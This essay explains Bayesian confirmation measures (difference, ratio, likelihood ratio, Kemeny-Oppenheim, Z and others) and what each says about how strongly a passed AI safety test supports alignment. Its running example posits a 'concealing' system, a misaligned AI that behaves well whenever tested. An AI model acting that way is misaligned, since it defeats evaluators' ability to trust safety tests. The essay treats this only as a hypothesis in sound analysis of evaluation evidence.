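# Measures of Bayesian confirmation and what they say about passed AI safety tests

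## How a passed safety test can count as evidence of alignment

Bayesian confirmation theory is a branch of the philosophy of science that uses probability to describe how evidence bears on hypotheses. It grew out of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic in the mid-twentieth century. In the version relevant here, evidence supports a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable. Philosophers have proposed several measures of how strong that support is, and these sometimes rank the same two pieces of evidence in different orders.

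Before releasing an AI system, developers test it for safety by placing it in situations where a harmful aim might show and recording what it does. If the system behaves well, it passes, and someone may then describe the pass as strong evidence that it is aligned. Whether that description is true may depend on the measure of confirmation one has in mind, because "strong" is a claim about the size of the support.

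### The hypothesis, the evidence and Bayes' theorem

Here, "aligned" means that the system pursues no seriously harmful aim in any situation it will meet in use. The claim that a system is aligned is therefore universal, like "all metals conduct electricity". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* uses the metals example to explain a point on which Karl Popper built his account of science. No number of conducting samples can prove the claim, since the next piece of metal might not conduct, but one piece that does not conduct refutes it. A safety test covers only a few of the situations a system will meet, so a pass cannot prove alignment, though it can still make alignment more probable.

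A probability of 0.6 that a trained AI system is aligned reflects what the assessor knows, because the system already either is or is not aligned. Maher's *Confirmation Theory* (2005) uses the similar example of a coin that has either heads on both sides or tails on both sides. One may say that the probability of heads is 1/2, or that it is either 0 or 1 and one does not know which. Maher calls the 1/2 an inductive probability, which depends on the information one has, and the unknown 0 or 1 a physical probability, which depends on the coin. (Many Bayesians would instead call the 1/2 a degree of belief. Maher rejects that reading, but the argument below does not depend on which reading is right.) The chance that a system of a given kind passes a given test is closer to a physical probability, because one could in principle run the test many times and count the passes. David Lewis's "principal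 principle" connects the two kinds of probability. If the chance of a pass is 0.2 under a hypothesis, then someone who supposes that hypothesis true should expect a pass with confidence 0.2.

Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, in this case a pass. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before one takes the evidence into account, and the posterior, P(H | E), is its probability afterwards. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' theorem states that the posterior equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the overall probability of the evidence:

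P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Where several hypotheses H₁, H₂, … exclude one another and together cover every possibility, one finds the overall probability of the evidence by adding up their contributions:

P(E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) + P(E | H₂) × P(H₂) + …

This sum is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the priors, so a hypothesis becomes more probable exactly when its likelihood is above that average.

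A passed test can raise the probability of a hypothesis only if its prior is above zero, because the prior is a factor in the numerator of Bayes' theorem and a prior of zero stays zero whatever the test shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes how Carnap's early systems gave universal claims a probability of zero in an infinite domain. The system that Jaakko Hintikka published in 1966 avoided this problem.

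### Two senses of "confirmed"

Calling a hypothesis confirmed can mean that it is now probable or that the evidence has made it more probable than it was. Fitelson's *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* recounts that Carnap separated these meanings in 1962, calling them "firmness" and "increase in firmness". They are now more commonly called absolute confirmation, which requires a probability above some threshold of at least one half, and incremental confirmation, which requires a rise in probability.

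The probability that a model is aligned can be high even if the last test it passed barely raised it. Suppose a developer has good reason to put that probability at 0.95, then runs an easy test that an aligned model is certain to pass and a misaligned model passes 98% of the time. If the model passes, the probability of alignment rises only from 0.95 to 0.951.

Conversely, evidence can confirm a hypothesis incrementally and still leave it improbable. Maher takes the hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads on all of 1,000 tosses. A head on the first toss doubles the hypothesis's probability, but it remains extremely improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives a more realistic example, in which a positive test raises the probability that a patient has a very rare disease, but the patient still probably does not have it.

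Evidence can even lower the probability of a hypothesis that stays probable. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man who likes red wine is 90% sure that the bottle he will get for his birthday is red. He learns that it is Austrian, which on his figures favours white and rosé, and his confidence in red falls to 40/46, or about 87%. He would still bet on red and buy red wine glasses. The entry calls degrees of incremental confirmation "at best misleading" in such a situation, since what he should do depends only on his new probabilities. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good held in 1968 that a hypothesis whose probability has fallen has not been confirmed at all, even if it is still nearly certain.

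These positions seem to answer different needs. Someone deciding whether to release a system needs the posterior and an estimate of how much harm a mistake would do, while someone asking what a particular test contributed needs the change in probability. The claim that a pass is strong evidence of alignment is about the change, so a developer can't defend it just by citing a posterior of 0.95. The two are easy to confuse, partly because ordinary speech doesn't settle which one is meant. Maher argues that the everyday word "confirmed" fits neither concept, since nobody would call the all-heads hypothesis confirmed after one toss, and nobody would say that evidence confirmed a hypothesis whose probability it reduced. From here on, "confirms" has the incremental sense.

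### The running example

Before testing a new system, a tester thinks it has a 0.6 probability of being aligned, a 0.3 probability of being openly misaligned (misaligned in a way that often shows under test), and a 0.1 probability of being concealing (misaligned but well behaved whenever someone tests it). An aligned or concealing system is certain to pass the test, and an openly misaligned one passes with probability 0.2. The system takes the test and passes.

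| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of passing | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.789 |
| Openly misaligned | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.079 |
| Concealing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.132 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.76 | 1 |

The overall probability of a pass is 0.76. Dividing each product by 0.76 gives the posteriors, so the probability of alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.60/0.76, or 0.789. The probability of open misalignment falls by 0.221. The other two hypotheses gain that amount in proportion to their priors, so the pass also makes concealment a little more probable.

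Several measures of confirmation also need the false-pass rate, the probability that a misaligned system passes. The two kinds of misaligned system have a combined prior of 0.4 and contribute 0.16 to the probability of a pass, so the rate is 0.16/0.4, or 0.4. This rate depends on the tester's priors for the two kinds as well as on the test. If the tester thought a larger share of misaligned systems were concealing ones, the rate would go up even though the test had not changed.

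All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured their counterparts for a real system. The least realistic assumption is that an aligned system always passes. Alignment is defined by the aims a system pursues, and a system with harmless aims will sometimes fail because it misreads an instruction or the scoring goes wrong. If an aligned system passed only 95% of the time, the posterior after a pass would fall slightly, from 0.789 to 0.781. The change matters more after a failure, when the probability of alignment would be about 0.11 instead of zero.

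The list of hypotheses is also incomplete. It omits, for instance, the possibility that a misaligned system hides its aims imperfectly and fails one test in a hundred. Statisticians use a "catch-all" hypothesis to cover whatever their list omits, and the example in effect gives it a probability of zero.

The figure of 0.789 follows by arithmetic from the chosen numbers. In Fitelson's view, though, any such result amounts to evidential support only for a person who also knows that the probability model correctly describes the process that produced the evidence. He gives the example of drawing a card from a standard deck and learning that it is a ten or a jack. Under the usual model of random draws, this raises the probability of a face card from 12/52 to 1/2, but a person who did not know that the draw was random would not be entitled to that conclusion. Similarly, a tester who has badly misjudged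 how often openly misaligned systems pass can do the arithmetic correctly and still be wrong about what the pass supports.

### Direction and size

Under the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, a function is a measure of confirmation only if it is positive when the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, zero when the evidence leaves it unchanged and negative when the evidence lowers it. All the measures therefore agree on whether evidence confirms a hypothesis, disconfirms it or is irrelevant to it. One can check which applies by comparing the posterior with the prior (0.789 against 0.6), or by comparing the probability of a pass if the system is aligned with the probability if it is misaligned (1 against 0.4). The two comparisons always agree if the prior is strictly between 0 and 1. Here, the pass confirms alignment and disconfirms open misalignment on every measure.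 If aligned and misaligned systems were equally likely to pass, the result would be irrelevant to alignment on every measure.

The measures agree on whether evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that is enough to rule out some bad arguments. If a pass confirms alignment, a failure must disconfirm it, because the prior is an average of the two possible posteriors, which cannot both be higher than it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this rule with a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A forensic psychiatrist takes a child's report of abuse as confirming the father's guilt, but would have taken a denial as confirming it too, on the theory that violence had prompted the denial. A critic of AI systems would make the same mistake by treating every failure as a sign of misalignment and every pass as a sign of concealed misalignment. In the running example, a pass does raise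 the probability of concealed misalignment, but it lowers the total probability of misalignment from 0.4 to 0.211. Likewise, developers who would attribute any failure to accident, without lowering their confidence in alignment, cannot claim that a pass raises it.

Fitelson is tempted to consider only the direction of confirmation, since he regards the qualitative claims as the most objective ones the theory offers. This approach is also supported by a mathematical result that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives from a convergence theorem of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir. In almost every possible world, once there is enough data, the accumulated data never disconfirms a true hypothesis or confirms a false one. The result holds for every measure of confirmation and uses only the sign of the number, not its size. But it assumes that the data will eventually be enough to distinguish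 any two possibilities, which test results cannot do if a concealing system passes every test. It also doesn't help someone who has called a pass strong evidence, because that is a claim about size.

By most of the measures in use, evidence for a single hypothesis with a fixed prior is stronger when it leads to a higher posterior. If the tester had used a harder test, which openly misaligned systems passed only 10% of the time, the posterior after a pass would have been 0.822. By those measures, that pass would have been stronger evidence of alignment than the one in the table.

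The disputes begin when the comparison involves different hypotheses or different priors. In the running example, the pass adds 0.189 to the probability of alignment and multiplies it by about 1.3. The first head in Maher's run of 1,000 tosses adds roughly 10⁻³⁰¹ to the probability of an all-heads run and multiplies it by 2. The pass is therefore far stronger evidence for its hypothesis on the difference measure, which uses the amount added, but the head is stronger on the ratio measure, which uses the factor.

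## The main confirmation measures and the case for each

The difference measure compares probabilities by subtraction and the ratio measure compares them by division. People disagreed about which comparison to use long before confirmation theory. *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* (Crupi, Festa and Buttasi, 2010) illustrates this with a story from the 1620s, when some Florentine gentlemen asked Galileo which of two estimates was worse for a horse worth a hundred crowns, ten crowns or a thousand. A priest named Tolomeo Nozzolini had picked the higher estimate, which was off by 900 crowns while the lower was off by only 90. Galileo thought the two equally bad, since each was off by a factor of ten.

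### The five main measures

The difference measure, which Carnap proposed in 1950, is the posterior minus the prior:

D = P(H | E) − P(H)

In the running example, D is 0.189.

The ratio measure goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who published a treatise on probability in 1921:

R = P(H | E) / P(H)

The pass scores 1.32 on R. By Bayes' theorem, R also equals P(E | H) / P(E), which here is 1/0.76. So the pass was 1.32 times as probable assuming the system is aligned as it was without that assumption. Many writers use the logarithm of R, which makes irrelevant evidence score 0 instead of 1.

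The likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

With the false-pass rate of 0.4, the ratio for the pass is 1/0.4, or 2.5. L is the logarithm of this ratio. I. J. Good made L central to his 1950 account of evidence. He had worked with Alan Turing on German naval codes during the war, and Turing had used the same logarithm to add up clues.

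The likelihood ratio is also the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis. The odds are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5. The philosopher James Joyce compares the two scales to a traveller who can report being two thirds of the way there or having gone twice as far as remains. The pass multiplies the odds on alignment by 2.5, from 1.5 to 3.75 (0.789/0.211). The likelihood ratio therefore applies Galileo's idea of distance to odds instead of probabilities.

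John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim built a measure from the same two likelihoods in 1952:

KO = (P(E | H) − P(E | not-H)) / (P(E | H) + P(E | not-H))

For the pass this is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. KO equals the likelihood ratio minus one, divided by the likelihood ratio plus one. It therefore rises with the likelihood ratio, and the two are ordinally equivalent, meaning they always rank cases in the same order. However, KO runs from −1 to 1, while the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

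D and R measure how far a probability has moved from where it started. One can instead ask how much of the remaining distance to certainty the evidence has covered. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, proposed a measure, Z, that does this. When E confirms H,

Z = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / (1 − P(H))

and when E disconfirms H,

Z = (P(H | E) − P(H)) / P(H)

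Before the test, the tester put the probability that the system was not aligned at 0.4. The pass lowered it by 0.189, so Z for alignment is 0.189/0.4, or 0.47. The pass also lowered the probability of open misalignment from 0.3 to 0.079, a 74% drop, so Z for open misalignment is −0.74. Nicholas Rescher had already written down the formula in 1958, though he preferred a different one, and Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan used it in a model of medical reasoning in 1975.

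### Four other measures

The literature contains many other measures. Carnap also considered the covariance measure, P(H and E) − P(H) × P(E), which is the probability that the hypothesis and evidence are both true, minus what that probability would be if they were independent. Robert Nozick's N (1981) is the difference between the two likelihoods, P(E | H) − P(E | not-H). Halina Mortimer's M (1988) is P(E | H) − P(E). David Christensen and James Joyce each proposed S in 1999, which is P(H | E) − P(H | not-E). For a safety test, S is the posterior after a pass minus the posterior after a fail.

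| Measure | Calculation for "aligned" after the pass | Value | Possible range | Score of irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.789 − 0.6 | 0.189 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| R (unlogged) | 0.789 / 0.6 | 1.32 | 0 upwards | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 / 0.4 | 2.5 | 0 upwards | 1 |
| KO | (1 − 0.4) / (1 + 0.4) | 0.43 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0.189 / 0.4 | 0.47 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.76 | 0.144 | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0 |
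| S | 0.789 − 0 | 0.789 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| N | 1 − 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| M | 1 − 0.76 | 0.24 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

S is so high because a fail would have reduced the probability of alignment to zero. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, reports a reason Joyce gives for wanting S alongside D. If evidence was almost certain to turn up, D must be close to zero, but S can still be large.

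These four measures are awkward for judging what a particular pass contributed, because they can fall sharply even when the pass changes the tester's beliefs just as much. Suppose the scoring of the test is so erratic that an aligned system passes only one time in ten, and a misaligned one only one time in twenty-five. The likelihood ratio is still 2.5, and a pass still raises the probability of alignment from 0.6 to 0.789. D, R, L, KO and Z are all unchanged. But N, M and the covariance measure fall to a tenth of their previous values, with N going from 0.6 to 0.06, and S falls from 0.789 to 0.205.

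Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, exclude M and N from the measures of incremental confirmation because these measures violate their requirement that, for a given hypothesis, a higher posterior means more confirmation and equal posteriors mean equal confirmation.

Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, defends the requirement about equal posteriors with an argument about what an experimenter needs to record. Suppose two people each toss a coin 100 times and get 50 heads. The first had planned to make 100 tosses, and the second had planned to stop at the fiftieth head. Whatever the coin's bias, the result is twice as probable under the first plan, because it can occur in twice as many orders. This factor cancels in Bayes' theorem, so both people should end with the same posteriors. But N, M and the covariance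 measure give the first person twice the score of the second. For a Bayesian who thinks the stopping plan is irrelevant to what the tosses show, that is a good reason to set these measures aside. N and S may still be sensible measures of something else, such as how informative a test is before anyone has run it.

### What the numbers can and cannot be used for

The measures use different scales, so their values in the table can't be compared directly. The pass scores 0.789 on S and 0.189 on D, but this doesn't make it stronger evidence on S than on D, just as 68 degrees Fahrenheit is no warmer than 20 degrees Celsius.

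A single measure can be written in ways that give very different numbers. Crupi and colleagues, in the paper with the horse example, list four versions of R that rank every pair of cases identically. Dividing the posterior by the prior gives the pass a score of 1.32, and subtracting 1 from that gives 0.32. Dividing the posterior minus the prior by their sum gives 0.14, and dividing the posterior alone by that sum gives 0.57. Irrelevant evidence scores 1 on the first version, 0.5 on the last and 0 on the other two.

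To find a real disagreement between measures, we therefore have to compare how they rank at least two cases. The harder test mentioned earlier produces no disagreement, because all nine measures rank a pass on it above the pass in the running example. Crupi and colleagues constructed four cases that the measures rank differently. Their scores on four of the main measures are in the table below.

| Case | Prior | Posterior | D | R | Likelihood ratio | Z |
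|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 16 | 23.1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 21.0 | 0.93 |

R and Z rank the four cases in exactly opposite orders. D ranks case 2 first, and the likelihood ratio ranks case 1 first, with case 4 close behind. So whether the evidence is stronger in case 4 than in case 1 depends on the choice of measure.

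### Conditions that single out one measure

One way to choose a measure is to prove that only one meets a condition that any good measure should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several such theorems. They all assume that the score depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the evidence and their combinations, and that for a given hypothesis the score rises with the posterior. Ordinally equivalent measures count as one here, so a theorem that picks out L also picks out KO. If the scores of successive pieces of evidence must also add up, the theorems for D, R and L fix the formula too, with logarithms for R and L.

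The condition that yields D concerns disjunctions (claims of the form "A or B"). It requires that adding a rival hypothesis increase the degree of confirmation exactly when the evidence has made that rival more probable. Suppose exactly one person committed a burglary, and a clue raises the probability that it was Smith from 0.01 to 0.10 and the probability that it was Jones from 0.50 to 0.51. Since the clue made Jones slightly more probable, it must confirm "Smith or Jones" more than it confirms "Smith". D meets this requirement, rising from 0.09 for "Smith" to 0.10 for "Smith or Jones". But the likelihood ratio drops from 11 to 1.5, and R drops from 10 to 1.2. (Z rises in this case, but in others it rises when the added suspect has become less probable.) I suspect that many detectives would favor the likelihood ratio here, since the clue makes Smith ten times as probable and barely changes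 the probability that it was Jones.

The condition that yields R is the law of likelihood, on which evidence confirms one hypothesis more than another exactly when the evidence is more probable under it, and confirms both equally when it is equally probable under both. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, describes a deck that makes this hard to accept. It has 10,000 cards, of which 99 are diamond face cards, one is a heart face card, and the rest are black cards with no face. Someone draws a card and reports that it is a face card. Every diamond and heart in the deck is a face card, so the report has probability 1 under either hypothesis. By the law, the report therefore confirms both hypotheses to the same degree, and R is 100 for each. But the report raises the probability of a diamond from about 0.01 to 0.99, and that of a heart from 0.0001 to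 0.01. D is 0.98 for diamond and 0.01 for heart, and the likelihood ratios are 9,901 and 101.

L follows from a condition called modularity. Suppose a patient takes two blood tests whose results are independent given whether the patient is ill, and each test is four times as likely to be positive for an ill patient as for a healthy one. Modularity requires that a positive result on one test count for the same amount whether or not the other result is already known. Starting from a prior of 0.5, the two positive results raise the probability of illness to 0.8 and then to 0.94. The likelihood ratio is 4 both times, whereas D falls from 0.30 to 0.14, R falls from 1.6 to 1.18, and Z rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Modularity does not apply to tests that tend to err on the same patients.

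The argument for Z uses two conditions, both of which come from treating confirmation as a weaker form of logical proof. One of them, contraposition of confirmation, says that if E confirms H, then not-H confirms not-E to the same degree. For example, drawing a jack proves that the card is a face card, and drawing a non-face card proves that it isn't a jack. These two implications are logically equivalent, and Z is 1 for both. D is 0.77 for the first and 0.08 for the second, because "not a jack" was already very probable before the draw.

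Commutativity of disconfirmation is the principle that if E disconfirms H, then H disconfirms E to the same degree. For example, a card can't be both an ace and a face card, so each rules out the other. Crupi and colleagues extend this to uncertain evidence with two devices that inspect a card from an ordinary deck, one reporting whether it is an ace and the other whether it is a face card, each with 95% accuracy. The reports "ace" and "face" are almost incompatible, and they see no reason why either should count more heavily against the other. If the devices err independently, Z is −0.47 in both directions, but D and the likelihood ratio differ. D is −0.12 and the likelihood ratio is 0.46 when "ace" is evidence about "face", compared with −0.06 and 0.50 when "face" is evidence about "ace".

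Given the shared assumptions, no measure can satisfy more than one of the conditions for D, R and L. The theorems show what each choice of measure entails, but they don't settle which one to choose. Someone undecided between D and L will probably be just as undecided between the disjunction condition and modularity.

### Arguments for R and D

In the title of a 1996 paper arguing for R, Peter Milne called log R the one true measure of confirmation. Steel gives what is probably the best reason for a Bayesian to agree, at least when likelihoods are equal. When the same evidence bears on two hypotheses, the ratio of their posteriors is the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods. Any difference between the priors must come from earlier information. So if the likelihoods are equal, the new evidence doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses and ought to confirm them equally.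 Steel finds neither this argument nor the case against it compelling.

The argument seems right that the report of a face card gives no reason to change one's relative confidence in diamonds and hearts. But it doesn't follow that the report supports each of them equally, unless support is purely comparative, which the critics of R deny.

R also faces objections that don't involve rival hypotheses. Learning that a card is a jack multiplies the probability that it is a face card by 13/3, and learning that it is a face card multiplies the probability that it is a jack by the same factor. R therefore rates the two pieces of evidence as equally strong, even though only the first proves its hypothesis. R also treats a hypothesis and its negation unequally. In the running example, the natural logarithm of R is 0.27 for "aligned" and −0.64 for "misaligned", so the pass would count more than twice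 as heavily against misalignment as for alignment. D, L, KO and Z all give the two claims scores of equal size and opposite sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a near-consensus that the objections to R succeed, and contrasts Milne's 1996 paper with his 2010 paper, by which time he had retreated from his earlier position.

D has had fewer explicit defenders in this debate, though the encyclopedia names Franz Huber (2008) as one. The more familiar support for D comes from examples. In one by Elliott Sober, one hypothesis rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another from 0.0001 to 0.001. Sober thought the rise to 0.9 was clearly the larger change in plausibility, but R scores it lower, at 9 against 10. Roberto Festa gave an example that counts against D, in which one hypothesis rises from one in a million to 0.1 and another from 0.7 to 0.8. D scores the two increases almost the same,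 even though the first hypothesis has gone from ridiculous to worth taking seriously.

I don't think examples like these can settle much, because a small change to the numbers reverses the intuition. D has a practical advantage that the examples don't show. If misalignment would cause a fixed amount of harm, the expected harm from releasing a system is that amount times the probability of misalignment. A pass that scores 0.189 on D therefore lowers the expected harm by 0.189 times that amount, whatever the prior was. None of the other four main measures has this property. That makes D a natural choice for measuring how much a test result matters to a particular decision, though it's less clear that this is what "strong evidence" means.

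### Arguments for L

Good favored L largely because weights of evidence can be added. If two results are independent given the hypothesis and given its negation, one can score each separately and add the logarithms, without knowing the prior or the order of the results. The computer scientist David Heckerman gave an early derivation of L from conditions like these in 1988. In 2015, Olav Vassend argued that the measure must be L if confirmation is to be measured on an interval scale. On such a scale, as on a thermometer, equal gaps represent equal amounts, so one can say that two rises were equally large. Someone who only wants to know which of two passes is stronger evidence needs a ranking, not an interval scale, and so can reject Vassend's starting requirement.

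In 2009, José Zalabardo gave a different argument for the likelihood ratio, by eliminating its rivals. He uses an example from George Schlesinger in which engineers discover a flaw in a type of aircraft, raising the probability that one will crash on a given flight from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In a second case, bad weather raises a soldier's risk of dying on a glider mission from 26% to 27%. The flaw seems much stronger evidence of a crash than the weather is of a death, but D is about 0.01 for both, so Zalabardo rejects D. He rejects N because it can give a lower score to evidence that produces a higher posterior for the same hypothesis.

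Zalabardo uses a medical example to rule out R. Most people with asthma wheeze, and few people without it do. Suppose weight loss is as common among people with lung cancer as wheezing is among people with asthma, but is also fairly common among people without lung cancer. Zalabardo thinks wheezing is then better evidence of asthma than weight loss is of lung cancer, because it produces fewer false positives. The likelihood ratio always gives this result, but R sometimes doesn't, because it also depends on how common the two diseases are.

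Roche replies to the aircraft example by changing the soldier's numbers. The flaw still raises the aircraft's probability of crashing from one in a billion to one in a hundred, but the weather now raises the soldier's risk from 1% to 99%. The weather seems far stronger evidence than the flaw, and D ranks it higher, by 0.98 to 0.01. R and the likelihood ratio both rank the flaw far higher, with likelihood ratios of about ten million for the flaw and 9,801 for the weather. Against the asthma argument, he describes one hypothesis that goes from 0.99 to almost 1 on a likelihood ratio of 200,000, and another that goes from 0.05 to almost 1 on a likelihood ratio of 100,000. It's at least not obvious that the evidence is stronger in the first case.

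David Glass and Mark McCartney, who accept Zalabardo's conclusion, noticed a tension in his argument in 2015. The aircraft example seems to work because the relative increase is so large, yet his rule about false positives can favour a hypothesis with a much smaller relative increase. In their illustration, the probability of one hypothesis rises from 2/3 to 76/77, with a likelihood ratio of 38, and that of another rises from 1/10 to 19/25, with a likelihood ratio of 28.5. They therefore limit the rule to cases where the same evidence bears on two hypotheses. The limited rule still excludes R, and it also excludes Z because of how Z treats disconfirming evidence.

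Roche finds a small error in this version. If the evidence is impossible under both hypotheses, both likelihood ratios are zero whatever the false-positive rates are, so even the likelihood ratio breaks the rule. Requiring that the evidence be possible under both hypotheses fixes this. His larger objection is that Glass and McCartney say they want to measure how much the evidence increases the probability of a hypothesis, and he argues that the likelihood ratio doesn't do that on any natural reading. On the four readings he considers, the increase is measured from either the prior or P(H | not-E), and is either the plain difference or that difference as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

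Roche argues that the likelihood ratio does not measure how far evidence raises a hypothesis's probability, whether the distance is plain or relative and whether it is taken from the prior or from P(H | not-E). If it measured plain distance from the prior, evidence that proves a hypothesis should count for more when the prior was 0.01 than when it was 0.99, but the likelihood ratio is infinite in both cases. The same example rules out plain distance from P(H | not-E), with that probability in place of the prior. Relative distance from the prior is harder to rule out, because the likelihood ratio meets the obvious requirements for measuring it. Roche argues that it still orders extreme cases wrongly. A rise from 0.01 to 0.99 has a likelihood ratio of 9,801, while a rise from about four in ten million to 0.01 has one of more than 20,000, even though the second rise is only a small step towards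 certainty. Relative distance from P(H | not-E) doesn't depend on the prior, but the likelihood ratio does.

Roche suggests that the likelihood ratio still has a use, as a measure of how well the evidence discriminates between a hypothesis and its negation. Suppose that two tests for two different diseases always detect the disease, but one gives a false positive for one healthy person in ten and the other for one in twenty. In a clear sense the second test is better, even if its disease is so common that a positive result hardly changes the probability that a patient has it. I find this the most helpful suggestion in the debate. "This pass is strong evidence of alignment" can mean that the test is good at telling aligned systems from misaligned ones or that the pass greatly raised the probability of alignment, and a developer who says it may not have decided which meaning they intend.

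### Arguments for Z

Crupi and Tentori argue for Z on the grounds that confirmation should extend deductive logic, so evidence that proves its hypothesis should score higher than any evidence that falls short of proof. Crupi and colleagues use a fair die to show that D and R violate this requirement. Learning that the die landed on 2 proves that it landed on 2 or higher, and raises the probability of that claim from 5/6 to 1. Learning that it landed on 1 or 2 raises the probability that it landed on 1 from 1/6 to 1/2. D and R both score the second case higher, even though only the first is a proof. D is 1/6 for the first and 1/3 for the second, and R is 1.2 and 3. Z gets the order right, with 1 and 0.4. The likelihood ratio, L, does too, with infinity and 5, so the example supports Z and L equally against D and R.

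A defender of D can reply that a claim with a prior of 5/6 had only 1/6 left to gain, so the gain is small even if it makes the claim certain. Whether this is a good reply depends on whether we want confirmation to measure the change in probability or closeness to proof, and the die example doesn't settle that.

Crupi and colleagues also derive Z in another way, which at first looks like strong independent support for it. They take seven measures, including D, a version of R, S, M, N and the covariance measure, and divide each by its value when the evidence proves the hypothesis. The result is Z in all seven cases. In the running example, D becomes 0.189/0.4, the covariance measure becomes 0.144/0.304 and S becomes 0.789/1.667, all of which equal 0.47.

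This is less surprising than it seems, because each of the seven is D multiplied by a factor that depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis and the evidence. The covariance measure, for instance, is D times P(E). The same factor appears in the measure's value for proof, so it cancels in the division and leaves D divided by the initial doubt. The divisors are also not real maxima. S, for example, can never reach 1.667, because it is a difference between two probabilities. The result shows that rescaling D so that proof always scores 1 gives Z, not that seven separate ideas about evidence lead to the same measure.

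The symmetry conditions are better support for Z, since it meets both and the other measures that Crupi and colleagues examined do not. But Z has a weakness when evidence disconfirms a hypothesis, because its formula is then R minus 1. Suppose some evidence has an overall probability of 0.5, and two hypotheses each give it a probability of 0.1. Both hypotheses lose 80% of their prior and score −0.8, whether they began at 0.1 or at 0.4. Z follows the law of likelihood here, so anyone who rejected R because of the strange deck should also be uneasy about Z when the evidence is unfavourable. The problem doesn't arise for passes that confirm alignment.

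### Experiments on people's judgments

Psychologists have tested which measure best matches how people judge evidence. Katya Tentori and colleagues ran the main experiment, published in 2007, with 26 participants and two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenters picked one urn at random without revealing which, and then drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, the participants judged how much that ball supported each of two hypotheses, that the urn was A and that it was B. Each measure predicts a degree of support for every draw, calculated from the contents of the urns and the balls drawn so far.

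In the original analysis, KO did better than several other measures, including D, N and the covariance measure. Crupi and colleagues reanalysed the same judgments with Z included. They correlated each measure's predictions with each participant's ten judgments and averaged the correlations.

| Predictor | Average correlation, urn A | Average correlation, urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
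| KO | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| N | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| M | 0.628 | 0.588 |
| R | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| S | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Covariance | 0.586 | 0.605 |
| D | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior alone | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The posterior fitted worst, so participants could apparently judge what a ball contributed without confusing it with how probable the urn had become. Z fitted best, but only slightly better than KO. The difference was not statistically significant for urn A and was borderline for urn B. Z fitted better than KO for 18 of the 26 participants on each hypothesis.

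The correlations in this experiment are probably ordinary linear ones, which depend on the shape of each measure's scale as well as on how it ranks evidence. The unlogged likelihood ratio, its logarithm and KO rank every draw identically, but they could still have different correlations with people's judgments. So the gap between KO and Z might partly reflect how people use a response scale, and not what they take to be stronger evidence. The experiment also used only one urn task, in which the two hypotheses started out equally probable. It therefore can't show how people would judge a hypothesis that was very improbable at the start, which is where the measures disagree most.

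Even a much larger gap wouldn't show that Z is the right measure. People often misjudge probabilities, and nobody revises the probability calculus because of it. Crupi and colleagues treat how accurately a measure describes human judgment as a separate question from whether it is sound as a theory of evidence. For example, N came third, well ahead of D and R, although it can give different scores to two results that lead from the same prior to the same posterior. We may learn from the experiment how an audience understands words like "strong evidence". If most people's sense of support is closer to Z or KO than to D, someone who reads that a pass is strong evidence of alignment may think it removed much of the doubt, when the writer meant only that the probability had risen by many percentage points.

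## Published arguments that depend on the choice of measure

Philosophers have used Bayesian confirmation to defend ordinary rules of scientific reasoning, such as the rule that varied evidence supports a theory better than repetitive evidence. These defences often work on one measure and fail on another. Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, called this the problem of measure sensitivity. A measure-sensitive argument needs a further premise, usually unstated, that a particular measure is the right one to use.

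### What ordinal equivalence preserves

L and KO, as noted earlier, are ordinally equivalent. In general, two measures c₁ and c₂ are ordinally equivalent when, for all hypotheses H and H′ and all evidence E and E′,

c₁(H, E) > c₁(H′, E′) exactly when c₂(H, E) > c₂(H′, E′)

An argument that relies only on comparisons, such as "E supports H more than it supports H′", therefore succeeds on both measures or fails on both. A threshold for strong evidence can also be converted from one measure to the other. For example, requiring a likelihood ratio of at least 10 is equivalent to requiring a KO of at least about 0.82.

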